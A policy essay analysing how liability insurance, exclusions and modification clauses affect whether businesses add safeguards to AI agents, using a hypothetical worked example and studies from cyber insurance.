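A business that has to pay for the damage its AI agent causes has a reason to prevent it. Insurance weakens that reason because the insurer pays instead, which economists call moral hazard. Exclusions and modification clauses return some losses to the business. Whether this makes agents safer depends mainly on how much the business has to lose and how much its insurer can observe.

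### A $40,000 safeguard

In a hypothetical case, a deployer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million liability to outsiders. A safeguard, such as having a person approve every large deletion, costs $40,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. It prevents $100,000 of expected loss a year, well above its cost.

The deployer has no insurance and only $3 million in assets. If the liability arises, the deployer loses all $3 million and the victims bear the other $7 million. The safeguard therefore saves the deployer only 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, so the deployer declines to spend the $40,000. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay the full judgment against it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

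Once the deployer has $10 million of cover, an insurer that can see the safeguard and price it will charge about $100,000 less, ignoring expenses, so the deployer buys the safeguard. If the insurer cannot see the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way. The deployer then saves nothing by buying the safeguard and loses even the $30,000 incentive it had before it was insured.

The deployer has little reason to buy that much cover, though, because most of it would protect other people. Even with the discount, the policy would cost at least $100,000 a year and the safeguard another $40,000, while the deployer's expected loss without either is only $60,000. Trout concludes that judgment-proof companies will buy enough insurance only if the law requires it, although a large customer could also insist on it in a contract.

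A modification clause can help an insurer that cannot monitor its customers. The clause ends the cover if the deployer removes the safeguard, and the insurer needs to check for this only when someone makes a claim. For example, if removing the safeguard would save the deployer $40,000 but leave it with a 2% chance of losing $3 million, the deployer would keep the safeguard because the expected loss of $60,000 exceeds the saving.

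The clause stops working when the deployer has less than $2 million. A deployer with $1.5 million has an expected loss of only $30,000, so it drops the safeguard. If the agent then causes the $10 million liability, the insurer refuses to pay and the victims share $1.5 million.

The calculation also assumes that the insurer will discover the removal after a loss. If it does so in only half of cases, the $3 million deployer's expected loss falls from $60,000 to $30,000, and the clause again fails to deter removal. To deter it, the insurer would have to discover the removal in more than two-thirds of cases.

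Real managers do not calculate this precisely. Trout argues that founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident and neglect rare disasters. A founder who puts the chance of the liability at 0.2% would put the expected loss from the clause at only $6,000. A $100,000 discount would still persuade that founder, because it is certain and arrives this year.

### Insurers as private regulators

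In their influential paper *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurance can make policyholders more careful, and that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting and using safety information. After selling a policy, an insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can also charge less than its competitors.

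A condensed version of their article, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, compares risk-based premiums to a tax on dangerous behaviour. A regulator has to decide whether to require a safeguard, while an insurer can charge more for cover without it and let each customer choose. If the approval step would cost one company $150,000 because its agent routinely deletes files, that company can sensibly pay the extra $100,000 in premium instead. A modification clause does not offer this choice, because a company that removes the safeguard loses its cover.

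Ben-Shahar and Logue also defend insurers that check a customer's application only after a claim, since inspecting every applicant would cost far more. Modification clauses save money in the same way. But Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer could ask deliberately vague questions so it can find a false answer later, and they expect courts to deal with the worst offenders. A clause about "material changes" to an AI agent carries a similar risk, because almost every agent will have changed somehow by the time of a claim.

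Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much less optimistic. They argue that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates, rather than making customers safer than they would be without insurance. They describe deductibles as an absence of insurance, not a tool for controlling moral hazard. Trout calls this misleading because a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests.

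The worked example narrowly passes Abraham and Schwarcz's test. Without insurance, the $3 million deployer would not buy the safeguard. Under the clause, it keeps the safeguard because removing it would put the deployer's own money at risk for every loss, including those the safeguard would not have prevented. The result would reverse if the deployer were slightly poorer or the insurer investigated badly.

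### The dispute over cyber insurance

Schwarcz has since applied his doubts to AI. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012, when officials hoped cyber insurers would identify the best defences and reward them with discounts, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff say this did not happen. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can miss gaps like those Travelers alleged at International Control Services.

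Most cyber insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They correspond to the insurer in the worked example that cannot see the safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers kept their assessments light partly to avoid losing brokers and customers to competitors. Insurers did not anticipate the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response.

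They expect AI to be harder still, because experts agree less about which safeguards work and many incidents never become public. They would prefer that governments require companies to report AI incidents and carry out audits and tests. They make an exception for visible and frequent harms, such as self-driving car crashes, which insurers may learn to predict fairly well.

Trout (2026) answers them directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for the AI insurer AIUC but says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, he and AIUC's co-founders, Dattani and Kvist, also make the commercial case that insurance can reward safer AI as it once rewarded safer buildings in Philadelphia.

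Trout first answers that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies, and they largely agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication. This weakens the claim that insurers cannot learn. But an insurer scanning from outside can find an unpatched server more easily than it can determine whether an agent asks before deleting a database. To check that, the insurer would need access to the agent's settings.

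He also argues that even crude premiums do some good, because an insurer that ignores safeguards still charges more as a company grows, which discourages risky activity. This argument works if the premium rises with the use of AI, but a premium based on revenue would not discourage a company from using AI more or from leaving out safeguards.

In his 2025 article, Trout sees little room for insurers to reduce small product failures, because customers who suffer those can already take their business elsewhere. He sees the most potential for insurers to reduce rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders, such as an agent breaking into strangers' systems. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. A deployer with $3 million in assets will more often get a standard form and little inspection, so its insurer has to rely on clauses.

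The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want laws that force AI companies to disclose more, and neither expects the market to produce good results on its own.

### What the data on cyber insurance show

Basic precautions appear to prevent incidents. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022) used a survey of 993 firms, 46% of which had suffered a cybersecurity incident in the previous 12 months. It estimated that four basic precautions cut the chance of an incident from 69% to 21% for a firm with many workers and significant revenue, but little internet presence and no high-risk business. The figures come from a survey, not an experiment, so firms that take precautions may also differ in other ways. Still, a gap this large suggests that an insurer could prevent many losses if it could get firms to adopt the right precautions.

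A report by the British security think tank RUSI, summarised in *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023), found growing evidence that cyber insurance raises minimum security standards, particularly among smaller businesses. It also found that insurers had not made their customers more disciplined about paying ransoms.

Oyima-Antseleve (2023) reached a less encouraging result for large US companies in his working paper *Ahead of the Breach*. He studied companies in the S&P 1500 share index from October 2022 to October 2023, using security ratings from SecurityScorecard, a firm that monitors companies' systems and grades them from A to F. According to SecurityScorecard's own analysis, companies graded F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those graded A. Oyima-Antseleve found that insured companies tended to be riskier and concluded that they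 were using insurance as a substitute for better defences.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Companies that already face more attacks have more reason to buy insurance, so insured companies would look riskier even if insurance had no effect on their behaviour. With only one year of ratings, it is hard to separate this adverse selection from moral hazard.

Comparing the same companies before and after they buy insurance is more informative. Marsh's *MythBusters* describes such a study, which the insurance broker carried out with the University of St. Gallen using more than ten years of records for clients with revenue under $1 billion. The researchers matched companies whose risk had followed a similar path, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that never did, accounting for size, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance increased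 the risk of a ransomware attack.

Marsh earns money by arranging cyber insurance, so it has an interest in the result, but the study's design is better than a simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies. The result is evidence against the fear that insurance makes companies much more careless or attracts criminals. However, Marsh does not report that attacks fell after companies bought insurance, which would be expected if insurers were greatly improving security. The study also measured only how often attacks happened, not how much damage they did.

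Evidence from other kinds of insurance supports Trout's view that the type of risk matters. He cites studies in which insurance seemed to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. He also cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who did then became about 30% safer.

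These studies suggest that insurers can raise minimum standards, especially when they can observe behaviour. They give much weaker support to the idea that buying a policy by itself makes a company safer. None of them tested a modification clause.

### When insurers leave

Unlike a modification clause, an exclusion gives a deployer no way to keep its cover by behaving well. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". It argues that in earlier periods insurers told customers what they had to do to get cover. Fire insurance underwriters, for example, founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities have since turned its model codes into law. State regulators have approved most large insurers' requests to exclude AI. An absolute exclusion does not specify which safeguards would restore a deployer's cover.

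Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects insurers' retreat from AI coverage to do some good. She argues that companies that bear their own AI losses will want better testing and human control over important decisions, and that the market will reward companies that provide both. Her examples are mostly of business advisers recommending such measures, so they do not show that companies have adopted them.

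Both views can be right about different companies. An exclusion leaves the deployer with $3 million uninsured for the loss again, so it would not buy a $40,000 safeguard that saves it only $30,000. A company with $20 million would save the full $100,000 and would buy the safeguard. An exclusion therefore makes the larger company more careful than a policy from an insurer that ignores safeguards would. It does not have that effect on the smaller company, whose victims also lose the insurance that would have paid them.

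An exclusion may also lead some companies to stop using an agent. CSIS worries that this will slow the adoption of AI, but whether that is a loss depends on how much the agent earns and how much harm it causes. If an agent without safeguards earns its deployer $50,000 a year and causes $200,000 a year in expected harm, everyone else is better off when the deployer switches it off. If it earns $500,000 and causes the same harm, abandoning it because of an exclusion does more harm than good.

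CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies control their AI. In the worked example, a verifier would let the insurer see the safeguard, which it otherwise cannot do. CSIS believes cyber insurance never developed an equivalent. The proposal depends on good standards to verify against, and those for AI agents are still new.

### Whether more liability would help

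Liability insurance can only pass on costs that the law imposes. If a deployer's contracts limit what customers can recover to a few months' fees, neither its premium nor the clauses in its policy will reflect customers' losses above that limit. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on AI policy that insurance probably will not work without liability, after the group's draft report suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

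Many legal scholars want strict liability for companies that sell AI, because victims may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. Mark Geistfeld warns, in an abstract that Robinette reproduces, that this could leave potential victims worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the AI company's liability insurer has to pay for the same injuries, customers also pay for that cover through higher prices. Strict liability would then benefit them only if the gain in safety were worth more than the extra cost of insurance.

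Geistfeld's argument is most persuasive for injuries, because so many people have health insurance. It is weaker for deleted business data. Some of the rental businesses in the hypothetical $2 million deletion might have insurance against a supplier's failure, but many small companies would not, so there would be less duplication.

Increasing ordinary liability does not solve the problem of limited assets. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* raises this problem for AI developers, which are much richer than a typical deployer but could cause much greater harm. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to keep it from getting worse.

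The Institute for Law & AI suggests expanding punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to deal with catastrophes that nobody can insure. A court could impose them after a near miss. For example, if an agent briefly disrupted one hospital and could easily have disabled hundreds, the developer might have to pay for some of the danger as well as the actual damage. The developer would then pay while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened, and insurers would find such awards very hard to price.

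### How a clause can make an agent less safe

A clause that prohibits every change can discourage useful ones. Suppose the deployer in the worked example has kept its approval step, so the chance of the $10 million liability is 1%. The agent's vendor offers a free patch that would halve that chance, but the policy covers only the version the insurer tested. The deployer stays fully insured if it ignores the patch, but installing it would end the cover and leave the deployer with a 0.5% chance of losing $3 million, an expected loss of $15,000. It will probably wait for the insurer's permission, even though the patch would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year. The insurer can avoid this by allowing security patches automatically and keeping the cover in place while it reviews other changes.

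These clauses can also discourage record-keeping. The threat of losing cover deters deployers only if the insurer is likely to discover what they changed, so a deployer that has removed a safeguard may prefer not to have a dated record of it. Trout writes that in cyber insurance, the lawyers that insurers supply after an incident have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff note that insurers' own claims records do not always show which safeguards were in place. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, reports that policyholders may also withhold information from insurers to protect their reputation or avoid legal trouble.

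This would be especially damaging for AI agents, since companies need logs to find out why an agent did something. An insurer could require the deployer to keep logs, while promising not to end cover over a problem the deployer voluntarily reports before any loss. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The database would be more useful if reporting to it didn't give insurers a reason to refuse a claim.

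A clause can also unintentionally favour the vendor's default settings. If an insurer has tested a product as the vendor ships it, the deployer best protects its coverage by leaving the defaults alone. But the defaults may not be the safest settings for data, as PocketOS's overly broad token showed. Narrowing an agent's access counts as modifying the system, so a badly drafted clause could penalise a deployer for doing it.

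Vendors could also gain commercially. A hospital might want to replace its vendor's general safety filter with a specialist one that recognises dangerous medical advice. If the policy requires the vendor's filter by name, the hospital must either keep the worse product or pay for both. The healthcare endorsement in Cottage Health's policy allowed a replacement control that was at least as effective, and the same wording would work here.

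Clauses that penalise a deployer for changes it cannot see are the hardest to justify. If a vendor replaces the model without telling the deployer, the deployer cannot choose to keep the old one, so the threat of losing cover cannot make it act more safely. The vendor can prevent the problem, but its contract may cap its liability at a year's fees. The clause leaves the deployer with the loss and gives the vendor no new reason to take care. Limiting the clause to changes that the deployer made, knew about or should have known about would remove this unfairness without rewarding deployers that ignore the vendor's notices.

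### Four ways to write the penalty

Even a clause that covers the right changes can impose the wrong penalty. The table compares four rules for a deployer that knowingly removed the $40,000 safeguard. The amounts assume that the insurer always discovers the removal. The last column shows what victims of the $10 million loss would receive from the insurer and the smaller deployer together.

| What the insurer does after the loss | Expected cost of removal to a deployer with $3 million | Expected cost of removal to a deployer with $20 million | Victims receive |
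|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing | $60,000 | $200,000 | $3 million |
| Pays nothing if the removal caused the loss, and otherwise pays in full | $30,000 | $100,000 | $3 million or $10 million |
| Pays half, because the premium would have been twice as high without the safeguard | $60,000 | $100,000 | $8 million |
| Pays in full, then recovers what it can from the deployer | $60,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |

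The safeguard prevents $100,000 of expected loss, so the ideal penalty for removing it is $100,000. If the insurer pays nothing once the safeguard is removed, the penalty is too harsh on the larger deployer, which would keep the safeguard even if it cost $150,000 a year, more than the loss it prevents.

Requiring the change to have caused the loss corrects this and also protects a company that made an irrelevant change. But it weakens the clause for the smaller deployer, because half of the losses that occur without the safeguard would have happened anyway, and the insurer must pay for those. The deployer's expected cost of removing the safeguard falls to $30,000, so it drops the safeguard. A causation test can also be hard to apply, since someone has to work out what the agent would have done with the safeguard in place.

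The test in English law is whether the breach could have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. This is a reasonable compromise for smaller companies. It would still protect a deployer whose change was irrelevant to the loss. If the missing safeguard could have prevented the loss, the insurer would not have to prove that it would have, and the $60,000 penalty would remain.

Paying half gives the best balance in this example. It creates the ideal penalty for the larger deployer and keeps the smaller one's penalty above $40,000, while the victims receive $8 million. English law already reduces claims in this way when a business carelessly gives an insurer incomplete information, though not when it breaches a warranty. After a loss, an insurer might exaggerate how much more it would have charged without the safeguard. The policy could prevent this by listing both premiums from the start,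 $100,000 with the safeguard and $200,000 without it.

The rule that protects victims best makes the insurer pay them in full and then lets it seek the money back from the policyholder. The UK's 2018 Act applies this rule to outside victims of self-driving cars. The insurer would lose $7 million on the smaller deployer, so it would have a strong reason to check the safeguard before a loss. It would also charge more, and some insurers might refuse to cover small companies at all.

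All four rules fail for the deployer with only $1.5 million, whose expected cost never exceeds $30,000. An insurer could inspect that company's agent before selling the policy, but inspection is expensive for a small customer. It may be cheaper to require a safeguard that the deployer cannot remove, such as a hosting company's 48-hour delay on every deletion.
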